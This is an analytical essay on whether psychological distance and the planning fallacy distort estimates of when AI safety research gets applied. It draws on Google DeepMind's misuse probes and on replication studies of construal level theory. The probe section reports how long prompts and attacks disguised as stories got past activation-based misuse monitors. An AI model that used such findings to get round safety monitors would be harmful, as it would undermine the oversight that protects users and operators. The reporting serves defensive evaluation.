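# Psychological distance and judging how close AI safety research is to application

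## What it means to judge how close safety research is to use

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether through misuse or unintended behaviour. Much of it falls into alignment agendas, which are lines of research meant to make AI systems do what people intend. Each agenda has its own methods and expected benefits. For example, one tries to work out from a model's internal states what it is computing, and another trains models on human judgments of their answers. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five large AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Most of these papers (795) came from the universities, which do not run the commercial systems where the results would be used.

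An applicability estimate is a judgment of how likely a result is to be applied, and when. Researchers make one, often without stating it, when they choose or drop a project. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, thinking current strategies would be enough. Funders make these estimates when they choose between grants, and some now put numbers on them. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave one research proposal a 37% chance of uptake without a donor's money and a 59% chance with the full $820,000 it requested. Laboratories make these estimates when they decide whether to have their engineers spend a few months on a published method.

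The estimates can be too optimistic or too pessimistic, and three ideas from psychology might explain why. Construal level theory links how far away a thing feels to how abstractly people think about it. The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect a task to finish sooner than similar tasks did. The third idea is the difference between forecasting from the details of a case and forecasting from a reference class, a set of similar past cases.

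### A probe for catching misuse

A company that sells access to a language model may want to know when a customer is using it to prepare a cyberattack. It could have a second language model check every conversation, but a checker as capable as the model itself might double the cost of the service. A cheaper alternative is a probe, a small classifier trained to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using only the model's activations. These are the long list of numbers the model computes for each token of text (a word or a piece of one). Since the model computes them anyway, the probe adds very little to the cost.

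Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe what happened when Google DeepMind tried this on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their simplest version, a linear probe, multiplies the activations $x_j$ of each token by a fixed set of weights $w$ and averages over the $n$ tokens of the prompt:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

If the score $s$ passes a threshold, the system flags the prompt. On short prompts, this linear probe missed 13.69% of attacks, slightly fewer than the 16.01% that Gemini 2.5 Pro missed when the team asked it to check the same attacks. On long prompts, where the team had placed the harmful request before, after or between whole code repositories, the probe missed 99.13%, probably because of the averaging. Fifty harmful tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contribute less than 0.01% of the average.

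The team found two ways around the problem. A more elaborate probe, trained on long prompts, missed only 1.34% of the long attacks but took 22 times as much compute to train. Another probe, trained only on short prompts, missed 3.03%. It scored the text in windows of ten tokens and used the highest window score instead of averaging over the whole text. Neither probe is safe against a determined attacker. The windowed probe still missed 42.46% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as innocent-looking stories.

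Both measurements were correct, but someone who saw only the short-prompt figure might have called probes nearly ready for a product, while someone who saw only the long-prompt figure might have dropped them. According to Kramár and colleagues, the findings "informed" Google's later deployment of misuse probes in Gemini.

### What counts as application

Strictly, application means using a research result to train, test, monitor or release a real AI system. Publishing or citing the result does not count. FutureSearch's 37% and 59% are forecasts for a proposal from Apart Research, a safety research organisation. The forecast outcome was that two unaffiliated safety actors would build on *or cite* the new research, so one citation from each would be enough, even if no AI system improved as a result.

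A method has been applied even if a laboratory uses it only once, in an audit before releasing a model, because the laboratory tested a real system with it. A forecaster who means sustained use would want to say so in advance. A paper that only changed how people think does not count. This rule is harsh on conceptual work, some of which may matter a great deal, but without it almost any widely read paper would count, and nobody could say when it had been applied. If the changed thinking later leads a company to build a particular test, the date of application is the date of that test.

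Google runs misuse probes on its users' traffic, so the technique is clearly in use. But the word "informed" in the Gemini paper leaves it unclear whether any one finding, such as the probe design that an automated search produced, is in the product or whether engineers only learned something from it.

Research can also stop just short of application. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for a model from the company Reflection AI and fitted it into two widely used programs for serving language models. There, it reduced output by 0.6% with one extra graphics processor. This work is thorough preparation, and it becomes application when the company screens real customers with the probe or relies on it in deciding whether to release a model.

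In-house use also counts as application, though some forecasters exclude it. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* mentions "strict non-affiliation rules" that limit which adoptions qualify for one proposal. Such a rule makes sense for a donor who wants proof that outsiders value the work, but it would exclude Google DeepMind's probes on Google's own model, which are one of the clearest cases of application in the field.

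### Likelihood, delay and remaining work

People who call a result "close to application" may mean any of three separate things: that somebody will probably use it, that its first use will come soon, or that little work remains.

A probe might need only three weeks of engineering and still be unlikely to be used, because the product team is already happy with its text classifier. Or the engineers might finish the probe in March but the company might not deploy it until November, because a probe is fitted to the activations of one model and the company would rather wait for its next model. A method that needs two more years of research can still be very likely to be used if a company has no other way to meet a commitment it has made.

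Misuse probes show the same separation. They were in use by January 2026, yet in November Alfano and colleagues still listed three problems that keep them from wide adoption. Probes on their own tend to be less accurate than a language model doing the same job, probes that learn from one label per conversation are poor at locating the harm within it, and scoring every token is practical only from inside the software that serves the model. In *Undercurrent*, Khatri (2026) similarly complains that existing tools for reading activations suit offline research and do not run inside serving software. Khatri's company, Wrynx, offers a library to fill that gap and so has an interest in there being one, but Alfano and colleagues also note that an earlier team had described such an integration without releasing it openly. An applicability estimate therefore has to specify the system as well as the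 method, because a company without Google's infrastructure still had a good deal of work to do on a technique that was already in use elsewhere.

### What the errors cost

Overestimating how close research is to use wastes money. By FutureSearch's figures, the $820,000 Apart Research grant raises uptake by 22 percentage points, at about $37,000 a point. If the true gain were five points, each would cost $164,000, and the donor could probably have done better elsewhere. In *How to Think about Progress*, Agar, Whatley and Weijers (2024) define "horizon bias" as the belief that technology will soon do whatever people can imagine it doing. Their example is the cancer researchers of the early 1970s who expected new chemotherapies to defeat the disease within five years.

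Underestimating how close research is to use means dropping work that would have been useful, and this error is harder to catch than overestimating. Funders can read the final report of a grant that came to nothing, but a project nobody funded has no outcome to compare with the forecast, so a funder can stay too pessimistic for years without finding out. Grant reviewers may well lean toward underestimating. In an experiment with mock reviews, *Peer review* (2022) found that a proposal's risks predicted reviewers' scores more strongly than its strengths did. That finding is about caution, though, and some of the caution may have been deserved.

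### How to score an estimate

Many statements about applicability can't be scored because they give neither a date nor a probability. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on defences for Anthropic's Claude models, says that linear probes "could potentially serve as viable first-stage classifiers". The claim is reasonable after a laboratory test, but no later event could show it to be wrong.

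The simplest measure of error in a forecast date is signed error, the actual date minus the forecast date. If a researcher expects use in 12 months and it takes 30, the error is +18 months. If the next forecast is 24 months and use comes after 10, the error is −14 months. The average, +2 months, shows that this researcher leans toward dates that are too early. The average size of the errors, ignoring their signs, is 16 months, which is a better guide to how far to trust the next date. Research that is never applied has no date of use, and leaving it out of these averages removes the worst cases of optimism.

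How the question is asked also matters. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey on a different topic, asked for some forecasts as a probability by a fixed date and for others as the date at which a fixed probability would be reached. The median of one set of 248 dates from AI researchers was about 2050, but the mean was 2074 because a few very late answers raised it. When the question asks for a probability by a fixed date, someone who thinks the event will never happen can answer with a low number.

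For probabilities the usual measure is the Brier score: the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all forecasts. Lower is better. For the 59% forecast above, assuming the donor pays in full:

- uptake happens: (0.59 − 1)² = 0.168
- uptake does not happen: (0.59 − 0)² = 0.348

Answering 50% to everything earns 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster who cannot beat 0.25 has added nothing to a coin.

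A single Brier score mixes two skills, calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are calibrated if events happen about as often as their probabilities imply, so that about 20% of the things they give a 20% chance do happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the things that happen than to those that don't. Supp ​ose people eventually apply two of ten safety projects. A forecaster who gives every project 20% gets a score of 0.16, and so does one who gives 60% to the two that succeed and 40% to the other eight. The first is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose between projects. The second ranks the successes above the failures, but the probabilities imply 4.4 successes instead of two. The second forecaster is therefore more useful to a funder with money for two grants, while the first is more useful to a laboratory deciding how many engineers to set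 aside for adopting new methods.

### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have run the most direct test of whether psychological distance distorts estimates of how close safety research is to use. Experimenters would recruit alignment researchers or their funders, make a piece of research feel nearer to half of them and further away to the rest, and compare both groups' forecasts with what later happened. Without such a test, the case that psychological distance explains errors in this field depends on evidence from other fields.

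The gap is not very surprising. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They describe research with human subjects as rare in the field, held back by lack of time, money and participants, and found that technical researchers tended to value it less than others did. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, did survey about 125 alignment researchers, but a questionnaire about views cannot show how changing the distance affects a judgment.

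The most relevant experiments are about business. *Quantum leaps or baby steps?* (Mount, Baer and Lupoli, 2021) first reports a field study of 120 decision-makers considering quantum key distribution, a way of securing messages. The university's press release, Savat's *Study* (2021), gives the number as 300. In the experiment that followed, Savat reports, nearly 500 managers played an executive deciding whether to buy self-driving taxis. Some first answered "why" questions, meant to make them think abstractly, and others answered "how" questions. Managers far from the technology were less willing to invest, but thinking about "how" reduced their reluctance.

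Falchetti, Cattani and Ferriani (2022), in *Start with “Why”, but Only if You Have to*, seemed to find the opposite for beginners. Members of the public found a new fitness tracker more attractive when the pitch explained why to use it (9.73 against 8.56 on a combined rating), while professional investors preferred the pitch that explained how (7.76 against 6.36). But Mount and colleagues use "expertise" to mean knowledge of the technology, while Falchetti and colleagues use it to mean practice in judging ideas. A grant-maker who reads hundreds of proposals a year but has never trained a model is a novice by the first definition and an expert by the second. Both studies suggest that this person would be more enthusiastic after a "how" description. Neither measured whether the enthusiasm was justified, which is what matters when estimating applicability.

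Two newer randomised experiments show that feelings of distance can change without a proportionate change in judgments. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), American adults wrote a story, with an AI system's help, about their own lives after a policy failure. Compared with reading an expert's story, this made the risk feel closer by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellite security. Support for the policies rose by 0.16 for science funding and 0.54 for satellite security. In the science-funding study, closeness rose by 0.55 among people who knew little about the subject and 0.16 among the rest, which is some reason to expect a smaller effect on specialists.

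The August 2024 essay *Near mode thinking on AI*, by a safety researcher, describes how designing actual tests for the next model changed the writer's views. Automating alignment research had seemed like a public-relations goal, but the writer began to take it seriously after picturing how a particular company would do it. The revised view has held up at least in part, since Kramár and colleagues used an automated search to find one of their better probe designs. But the essay is one person's account, and that person chose which changes of mind to write about.

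*Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk* is an earlier attempt to apply psychology to judgments about AI risk. The writer drafted it in 2018 as an overview for a longer report on AI safety, covering only biases whose experiments had replicated well, but cut it because a prospective coauthor worried that AI researchers would not know the field it came from. Limiting the overview to well-replicated biases was sensible, because a finding that is unreliable in psychology does not become more reliable when applied to another field. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* has now tested construal level theory with 11,775 participants.

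## Psychological distance: the theory and whether its evidence holds

Construal level theory holds that the further away something feels, the more abstractly people think about it. *Temporal Construal* (Trope and Liberman, 2003) sets out the theory for future events and uses it to explain why people's preferences for next year differ from their preferences for tomorrow. If the theory is right, a grant-maker considering a method for the AI systems of 2030 would think about it more abstractly than an engineer who has to install it next week, even if both have read the same paper.

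### Four kinds of distance

In *Construal-level theory of psychological distance*, Trope and Liberman (2010) define psychological distance as distance from the self, here and now. Something can be distant in time, space or social relation, or because it is unlikely or imaginary.

All four kinds of distance apply to the misuse probe. The company might switch on the probe this Friday, or wait for a model it will release in two years. The team that runs the servers might sit down the corridor or on another continent. The analyst who responds to the probe's alarms might be a colleague with the same training as the researcher, or a stranger in a security department. The chance that the company adopts the probe might be 95% or 5%. A Google engineer working on Gemini is close on most of these dimensions, while a doctoral student with the same idea may be far away on all of them.

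Likelihood is an awkward dimension of distance here, because it is part of what the forecaster is trying to judge. Someone who starts out doubting that any company will adopt a method already sees it as more distant and so, according to the theory, will think about it more abstractly. That first impression could then affect how closely they look at the evidence that ought to correct it.

### "Why" and "how"

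Trope and Liberman use "construal" to mean the way a person pictures something. A high-level construal keeps the few features that make the thing what it is, and a low-level construal includes the details around them. Changing a high-level feature changes the meaning of an event much more than changing a low-level feature does. For an action, the high level is why someone does it and the low level is how. In their example, "conducting a study" is "advancing science" at the high level and "entering the data collected this morning" at the low level.

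For the probe, the high level is stopping people from preparing cyberattacks with the model. The low level includes whether the probe averages its score over the whole prompt or takes the highest score from any window of ten tokens. That choice does not change the probe's purpose, but on long prompts, averaging missed nearly every attack, while taking the highest score caught nearly all of them. A detail that hardly matters to a project's purpose can therefore decide whether anyone can use the project.

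Trope and Liberman trace people's tendency to think more abstractly about distant events to ordinary experience. People usually know few details about events far in the future and can often put off decisions about them, so they get used to thinking about such events in outline. The theory's bolder claim is that people keep this habit where it no longer makes sense, thinking in outline about a distant event even when they know just as much about it as about a near one.

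In one early experiment, people sorted 38 objects for a camping trip, such as a tent and a toothbrush, into as many groups as they saw fit. They made fewer groups when the trip was months away than when it was the coming weekend. In another, people listed what they expected from a good day or a bad day. They expected good days to be better, and bad days worse, when the day was a year away instead of tomorrow. So distance made each day seem more typical of its kind, rather than making the future look better overall.

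### Promise and obstacles

Trope and Liberman also separate the desirability of an action (the value of its end result) from its feasibility (how easy that result is to reach). Desirability concerns the "why" of an action and feasibility the "how", so they predicted that desirability would matter more in choices about the distant future and feasibility in choices about the near future.

In one test, students at Tel Aviv University chose assignments for a real course. The readings were either in Hebrew, their own language, or in English, which was harder for them. The topic was either interesting (such as romantic love) or dull (such as the history of social psychology). They would have one week for each assignment. Students chose an easy assignment over an interesting one when it started at once, but preferred the interesting one when it started nine weeks later.

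In another study, people planned how many hours they would spend on various activities. They planned 67.5 hours for the coming week and 81.5 for a week a year away. For the coming week, people who planned more academic work planned less of everything else. For the distant week, that trade-off disappeared, as though people planned each activity without considering the time the others would take.

The gambling experiments most resemble a funder's problem. A 90% chance of $6.67 and a 10% chance of $60 are both worth $6 on average. People bid for 20 such gambles, to be played either that day or two months later. They bid most for likely small prizes when the gambles were that day, and most for unlikely large prizes when they were two months away. Similarly, a funder deciding about this year's models might prefer a modest tool that some company will probably adopt. For the models of 2035, the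 same funder might prefer an ambitious scheme that will probably fail, even though the two are equally good bets.

### From distance to a wrong estimate

Applied to safety research, the argument runs as follows:

1. Research feels distant when its use is years away, uncertain, or up to strangers.
2. People think about distant things in terms of why rather than how.
3. The "why" of a piece of research is its promise, and the "how" contains the obstacles to using it.
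4. People give more weight to what they have in mind than to what they leave out.
5. So people judge distant research on its promise and neglect its obstacles.

Even if every step holds, it does not follow that people expect research to be applied sooner than it will be. They might estimate the obstacles correctly but neglect them when they decide what to fund. Trope and Liberman make this distinction when they suggest that overoptimistic decisions may come from "underweighting rather than overestimation of feasibility". A funder could correctly put the chance of application at 10% and pay for the work anyway because success would be so valuable. That grant may also be sensible. On this view, repeated disappointments would not teach the funder much, because the funder was not relying on the chance of success.

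The details of a project also include things that make it easier, such as how little compute a probe takes to run. Someone who thinks of the project as "finding out what an AI system is really up to" may suppose that it is decades from use. In this case, the abstract view makes use look further off than it is.

The effect of distance also depends on a person's starting opinion. According to the theory, distance strengthens whatever value people attach to the abstract description. Trope and Liberman give the example of an exam, where "cheating" sounds worse than "peeking at my neighbor's exam to compare answers", so the same act should seem worse at a distance. Likewise, distance would make a believer in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models) more hopeful about the probe and a sceptic more dismissive. Mount and colleagues found that managers were less willing to invest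 in self-driving taxis when they were far from the technology, which is hard to explain if distance always makes a technology seem more promising.

### Confidence about experiments nobody has run

Trope and Liberman argue that distance also encourages overconfidence, because people overlook the awkward details that would usually make them doubt their predictions. They describe a study in which Israeli students read an essay in favour of withdrawing from Lebanon and then predicted how its writer would behave. Some knew that the writer had been instructed to argue for withdrawal. These students allowed for the instructions and made more moderate predictions about the writer's behaviour the next day, but made little or no allowance for them when predicting a year ahead.

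*Predicting the near and distant future* (Nussbaum, Liberman and Trope, 2006) examined a kind of prediction closer to research forecasting. In the first study, people used a theory to predict the results of psychological experiments, and they were more confident when the experiments were further in the future. In three further studies, people predicted their own test scores. For distant tests, they ignored the format, such as whether the questions were multiple choice, and relied on how well they thought they knew the subject.

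Prompt length can affect the probe in much the same way that question format can affect a test. A researcher might have a good theory of why harmful requests leave a recognisable pattern in the activations, and might feel more confident in it for the models of 2030 than for a trial on Monday, when practical details such as prompt length will come up.

Nussbaum and colleagues measured confidence, and higher confidence is not always a mistake. If the theory behind a prediction is sound, the more confident forecaster will score better. Distance should also make someone more confident that a method will fail if their theory implies it will, so this effect, like the others, could raise or lower an estimate of applicability. Two of the three researchers devised construal level theory, which makes independent tests of its basic claim more important.

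### Near mode and far mode

The theory reached people who write about AI mainly through the economist Robin Hanson. In November 2008, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson discussed a new article by Liberman and Trope. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, was also publishing there. Hanson concluded that people who think about distant futures will be too confident, rely too much on theories and trends, and neglect feasibility. He later called the two styles of thinking near mode and far mode. The 2024 essay *Near mode thinking on AI* takes its title from Hanson's term.

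The names are convenient and describe something many people recognise in themselves, but they combine several claims. Saying that someone is "in far mode" about alignment can mean that the subject feels remote to them, that they are thinking abstractly, that they are overconfident, or that the remoteness caused the abstraction and overconfidence. It is easy to observe that a colleague is being vague, but showing that distance is the reason takes an experiment.

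### Small studies with large effects

The most widely used measure of abstraction is the Behavior Identification Form, a questionnaire from 1989. It lists up to 25 everyday activities and offers two descriptions of each. "Locking a door", for example, can be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". A person's score is the number of times they pick the abstract description, which gives the activity's purpose.

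Psychologists usually report the difference between two groups as $d$, the difference between their average scores divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how much individuals vary:

$$d = \frac{\text{average score}_{\text{far}} - \text{average score}_{\text{near}}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

In 1998 Liberman and Trope gave the form to 32 people, who imagined doing the activities either tomorrow or next year. The effect size was $d = 0.92$. If scores follow a bell curve, this means a random person from the "next year" group would score higher than a random person from the "tomorrow" group about 74% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

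*Does temporal distance influence abstraction?* (Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood, 2021) describes a 2015 meta-analysis that pooled 310 effects of distance on abstraction from 125 studies. The meta-analysis estimated the effect of temporal distance at about $d = 0.50$, with some signs that studies that found no effect had gone unpublished. Ledgerwood worked on that meta-analysis, and all three researchers now think it probably overestimated the effect.

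That could happen if journals print mainly significant results. The typical experiment in this literature had 70 participants. With 35 people in each group, a difference is statistically significant only if the observed $d$ is at least about 0.48. If the true effect is 0.08, most experiments will find nothing significant, and a few will overshoot by luck. The significant results will show effects of about 0.48 or more, so their average will be at least about six times the true effect.

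The older studies that used the Behavior Identification Form fit this pattern. In Sánchez and colleagues' list, the three smallest samples, with 26 to 34 people each, gave the three largest effects, between 0.68 and 0.88. The largest sample, from an unpublished study of 897 people, gave an effect of −0.18, opposite to the direction the theory predicts.

In a 2024 preprint, Maier and colleagues reanalysed the 2015 data with newer methods that correct for publication bias. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* reports that they estimated an effect of distance on abstraction close to zero and found far more positive results in the literature than studies of that size should produce. Such corrections depend heavily on assumptions about which studies went missing, as Sánchez and colleagues point out, so the reanalysis could not settle the matter without new data.

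Sánchez and colleagues tested 520 students at the University of California, Davis, and published their hypotheses, sample size and exclusion rules in advance. After picking the correct date to show that they had understood the instructions, the students spent a minute imagining their lives either one day or one year ahead, and then filled in the form. The 485 students who remained after exclusions chose, on average, 12.60 abstract descriptions out of 25 in the near group and 13.88 in the far group. The effect size was $d = 0.276$, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) from 0.097 to 0.455.

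This is good evidence that temporal distance has some effect, though the effect is less than a third the size of the one from 1998. After pilot studies gave inconsistent results, the team designed the procedure to make the distance vivid. They predicted that the effect would appear only when all 25 items were on one screen, but it was the same when the items were spread over several screens. They did not test the other kinds of distance.

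### Seventy-eight laboratories

In April 2026, Sofia Calderon and colleagues published a much larger test, *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, with data from 11,775 people in 78 laboratories, across 27 countries and regions and in 15 languages. It was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the plan before the team collected the data. Most participants were students, with an average age of just under 22.

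To find a trustworthy measure, the team first tested five existing measures of abstraction by directly telling people to think in either abstract or concrete terms. Only the Behavior Identification Form showed the expected difference, which was large ($d = 1.42$). This is a problem for older studies that relied on the other four, at least if those measures work no better on paper than they did on a computer.

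Each participant then took part in one of four experiments. Two of these repeated published studies as closely as possible. One was Liberman and Trope's 1998 study, and the other was a 2006 study in which 68 students in New York imagined moving to either a flat nearby or one outside Los Angeles. The team found no suitable study to repeat for social distance or likelihood, so they adapted the designs of the first two experiments. In the social experiment, people imagined the activities being done by someone much like themselves or by someone of another age and gender with different interests. In the likelihood experiment, they imagined helping a friend who had either a 95% or a 5% chance of moving house.

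| Distance | Abstract choices, near | Abstract choices, far | Effect ($d$) and 95% interval | Original effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time: tomorrow or next year | 9.09 of 19 | 9.41 of 19 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) | 0.92 |
| Space: own city or a distant one | 8.31 of 13 | 8.41 of 13 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) | 0.55 |
| Social: similar or dissimilar person | 10.60 of 25 | 9.28 of 25 | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) | no original |
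| Likelihood: 95% or 5% | 4.53 of 9 | 4.62 of 9 | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) | no original |

Only temporal distance had an effect in the predicted direction that the team could distinguish from zero, and the effect was an average of a third of one extra abstract answer out of 19. A random person from the "next year" group would score higher than a random person from the other group about 52% of the time. An experimenter would need 4,927 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. The typical earlier experiment had 70, which gave it a chance of about 5%.

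The social effect was sizeable and opposite to the predicted direction, which seems to be because the abstract descriptions on the form were more flattering than the concrete ones. A reviewer had warned the team about this possibility, and ratings the team collected confirmed the difference. For example, "showing friendliness" sounds kinder than "saying hello". Participants seem to have picked the more flattering, abstract descriptions for the person who resembled them. Once the team adjusted for how positive each description was, the social effect fell to 0.006. The same adjustment raised the temporal effect slightly, to 0.12, and left the other two near zero.

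So the form is flawed, but correcting the flaw does not restore the effects the theory predicts. The temporal effect also varied across the 19 activities. Five showed it clearly, and five clearly showed the opposite effect.

Sánchez and colleagues' interval and the multilab interval overlap between about 0.10 and 0.16, so both results could be right if the true effect of temporal distance is in that range. Alternatively, spending a minute imagining the future may have had a stronger effect than adding a phrase such as "next year" to each question.

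The Behavior Identification Form measures only part of what Trope and Liberman mean by abstraction. For instance, it doesn't measure the breadth of categories, which the camping experiment did. This matters less for applicability estimates than it might elsewhere, because the argument about promise and obstacles depends on the contrast between why and how, which the form does measure.

### A random sample of the literature

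Calderon's team chose their experiments partly for their fame, and a defender could object that famous studies are not typical. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a project presented at a conference in Budapest, avoids that objection by drawing 20 published studies at random. Researchers repeated each study with 2.5 times as many people, 6,513 in all, and 19 failed to replicate. The average effect was below a correlation of $r = 0.10$, equivalent to a $d$ of about 0.20.

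The factor of 2.5 comes from a standard method for judging replications. It makes the new study large enough to show that any effect is too small for the original study to have had a fair chance of detecting it. If a replication fails in this way, a small effect may still exist, but the original study was poor evidence for it.

The audit is weaker evidence than the multilab study for now, because it is a conference abstract. It does not list the 20 studies or separate those on abstraction itself from those on its supposed consequences, such as choices and predictions. But 19 out of 20 is a very lopsided result, and it agrees with the bias-corrected reanalysis, which used entirely different methods.

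### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the theory answered the multilab study in the same journal. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* is a commentary that attributes the failure to the way the laboratories carried out the project. It makes these complaints:

- Many participants were inattentive.
- Some were not native speakers of the language of the study.
- Some translations lost the intended meaning.
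- The manipulations of distance were confusing, weak, or mixed up with how positive things sounded.
- The checks on those manipulations did not test the ones that participants had actually experienced.

The defenders also reanalysed part of the multilab data and ran their own replication, and both times they found that temporal distance made people think more abstractly. They cite recent large, preregistered studies that support the theory, and propose two improvements to how journals run multilab replications. Calderon's team does not seem to have published a reply, but their original paper includes checks relevant to most of the complaints.

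Some participants were inattentive, but far too few to explain why the temporal effect was 0.08 rather than the original 0.92. About 17% could not pick out, from six options, the distance they had just imagined. Excluding them left the effect at 0.08, though its interval then just included zero. Some inattentive participants will have guessed correctly and stayed in the sample. But people who ignore the instructions contribute no effect, so if a fifth of a sample ignores them, the measured effect shrinks by only about a fifth. About nine in ten participants would have had to ignore the instructions to shrink the effect from 0.92 to 0.08.

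The results also count against the complaints about language. If bad translations had hidden a real effect, laboratories that used the original English should have found it, and the results should have differed from place to place. Calderon's team found no sign that country or language made a difference, and results varied between laboratories no more than expected by chance. Separate translators had also checked each translation by translating it back into English.

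The complaint about weak manipulations is harder to dismiss. To check that the distances felt different, the team asked each participant about an experiment they had not taken part in, so that earlier answers would not influence the rating. The differences were large, from $d = 0.98$ for time to 1.98 for likelihood. But people who have just read that near events "feel like they will happen soon" will naturally rate tomorrow as nearer than next year, and the rating does not show how far away next year felt to someone choosing between descriptions of brushing teeth. Sánchez and colleagues found a larger effect after a full minute of imagining, which gives the complaint some support. However, laboratories where the distances felt more different did not find larger effects on abstraction.

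The reanalysis and the new study both concern time. The multilab study also found an effect of time, so the remaining dispute is over how large the effect is and how reliably it appears. A new result on time doesn't strengthen the evidence for space, social distance or likelihood, and the theory looks so well suited to an academic researcher forecasting what a company will do because it combines all four.

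A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also raises questions about design and measurement, but mainly argues that psychologists should revise theories as evidence builds up instead of declaring them right or wrong. That is a reasonable general policy, and a revised theory might specify when temporal distance matters and for which judgments. Until such a version exists, the theory offers little guidance to people who forecast the use of research, because they can't tell whether the effect appears in their own case.

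### What remains of the argument

People do sense distance, and research plausibly feels remote when its use is years away and up to strangers. The evidence is weaker that distance makes people think more abstractly. Distance in time probably has a small effect, but the best evidence shows no effect for space, social distance or likelihood.

This limits how much the theory can explain. If distance changes an estimate only by making people think more abstractly, it cannot affect the estimate more than it affects abstraction, provided that the questionnaire measures abstraction fairly. That effect would be less than a tenth of a standard deviation on the multilab figure for time, or just over a quarter on Sánchez and colleagues' figure. Neither is large enough to explain forecasts that miss by years. Calderon's team note the same problem in the older literature, where distance appears to have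 large effects on choices and predictions. Either those effects are inflated too, or something other than abstraction produces them. The results of the coursework and gambling experiments, for example, could be real even if Trope and Liberman's explanation for them is wrong.

The claim that thinking about details changes people's judgments does not depend on distance. Scores on the Behavior Identification Form barely changed when people imagined next year, but they changed a great deal when experimenters told people to think abstractly. Interest in new technology also changed when Mount and colleagues, and Falchetti and colleagues, gave people "why" or "how" questions or pitches directly. A funder who works through how a company would install a probe may come away with a different estimate, whether the probe feels near or far. The new estimate may not be more accurate, which matters for any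 practice that asks forecasters to be concrete.

A simpler explanation is that people might neglect obstacles when judging distant research because they don't yet know what the obstacles will be. The experimenters gave people the same information about tomorrow as about next year, to isolate the effect of distance, but research forecasters rarely know as much about the distant future as about the near future. Nobody can say yet how long the prompts will be for a model that a company will build in 2030, how its activations will behave, or which team will be responsible for misuse. A funder may therefore leave these things out of an estimate, and making 2030 feel closer would not supply the missing facts.

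## The planning fallacy and the steps between a result and its use

People also overlook obstacles they have met many times before. Academics who take a full briefcase of work home on Friday expect to finish all of it, even though they often know they have never got past the first job or two on any earlier weekend. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) uses this example to introduce the fallacy, which is predicting that a task will finish sooner than it does despite knowing that similar tasks have run late.

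The term "planning fallacy" comes from Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department published as a paper in 1979. They call scientists and writers "notoriously prone" to the error. In their account, people focus on the parts of the current job and give too little weight to how long similar jobs took. Wishful thinking sometimes contributes, but people often make the same mistake even when they are penalized for it.

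Kahneman and Tversky's example is a building, which opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each kind of delay is unlikely, but there are many kinds. If there were ten, each with an independent 10% chance (invented figures), the chance of at least one would be $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. Planners who know this may add extra time, but Kahneman and Tversky think they rarely add enough, because the new date stays too close to the old one.

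### What the students predicted

Buehler and colleagues telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada, all in the final semester of an honours thesis. Each student predicted when they would submit it. They also gave one date assuming everything went as well as it possibly could, and another assuming everything went as badly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis came in. On average, students submitted 55.5 days after the call.

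| Forecast | Average prediction | Students finished by then | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 10.8% | 28.2 days |
| Best guess | 33.9 days | 29.7% | 22.6 days |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 days | 48.7% | 23.2 days |

On average, the students finished about three weeks after their best guess, and fewer than half met even their worst-case date. Four of the 37 had still not submitted two semesters later. The average excludes them, so it understates the delay.

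Students whose best guesses were later tended to finish later (the correlation was 0.77), so a supervisor could have used the guesses to work out who would finish first. The worst-case dates had a much smaller average bias because some were too late, which offset the ones that were still too early, but the typical error stayed at about 23 days.

In a second study, 104 students predicted when they would finish a piece of academic work and a job such as fixing a bicycle. The researchers told some of them that the study would check their accuracy. Those students were just as optimistic as the others, which suggests that the students' optimism wasn't simply an attempt to look efficient. On average, students were 74% certain of finishing their academic work by the date they gave, but only 37% finished by then.

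The researchers asked 78 students to say every thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. In the 67 usable recordings, 71% of the thoughts were plans for getting the work done, 3% were about what might go wrong, 6% were about past successes, and 1% were about past problems. When asked, the students could remember missing their own predictions. But they blamed their own lateness on causes that were more temporary and more specific to the one project than those they gave for a friend's lateness, which would make the experience seem irrelevant to the next project.

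The recordings do not prove that ignoring past experience made students finish late. Students who mentioned it were not clearly more likely to finish on time, but so few did that the study could hardly have detected a difference.

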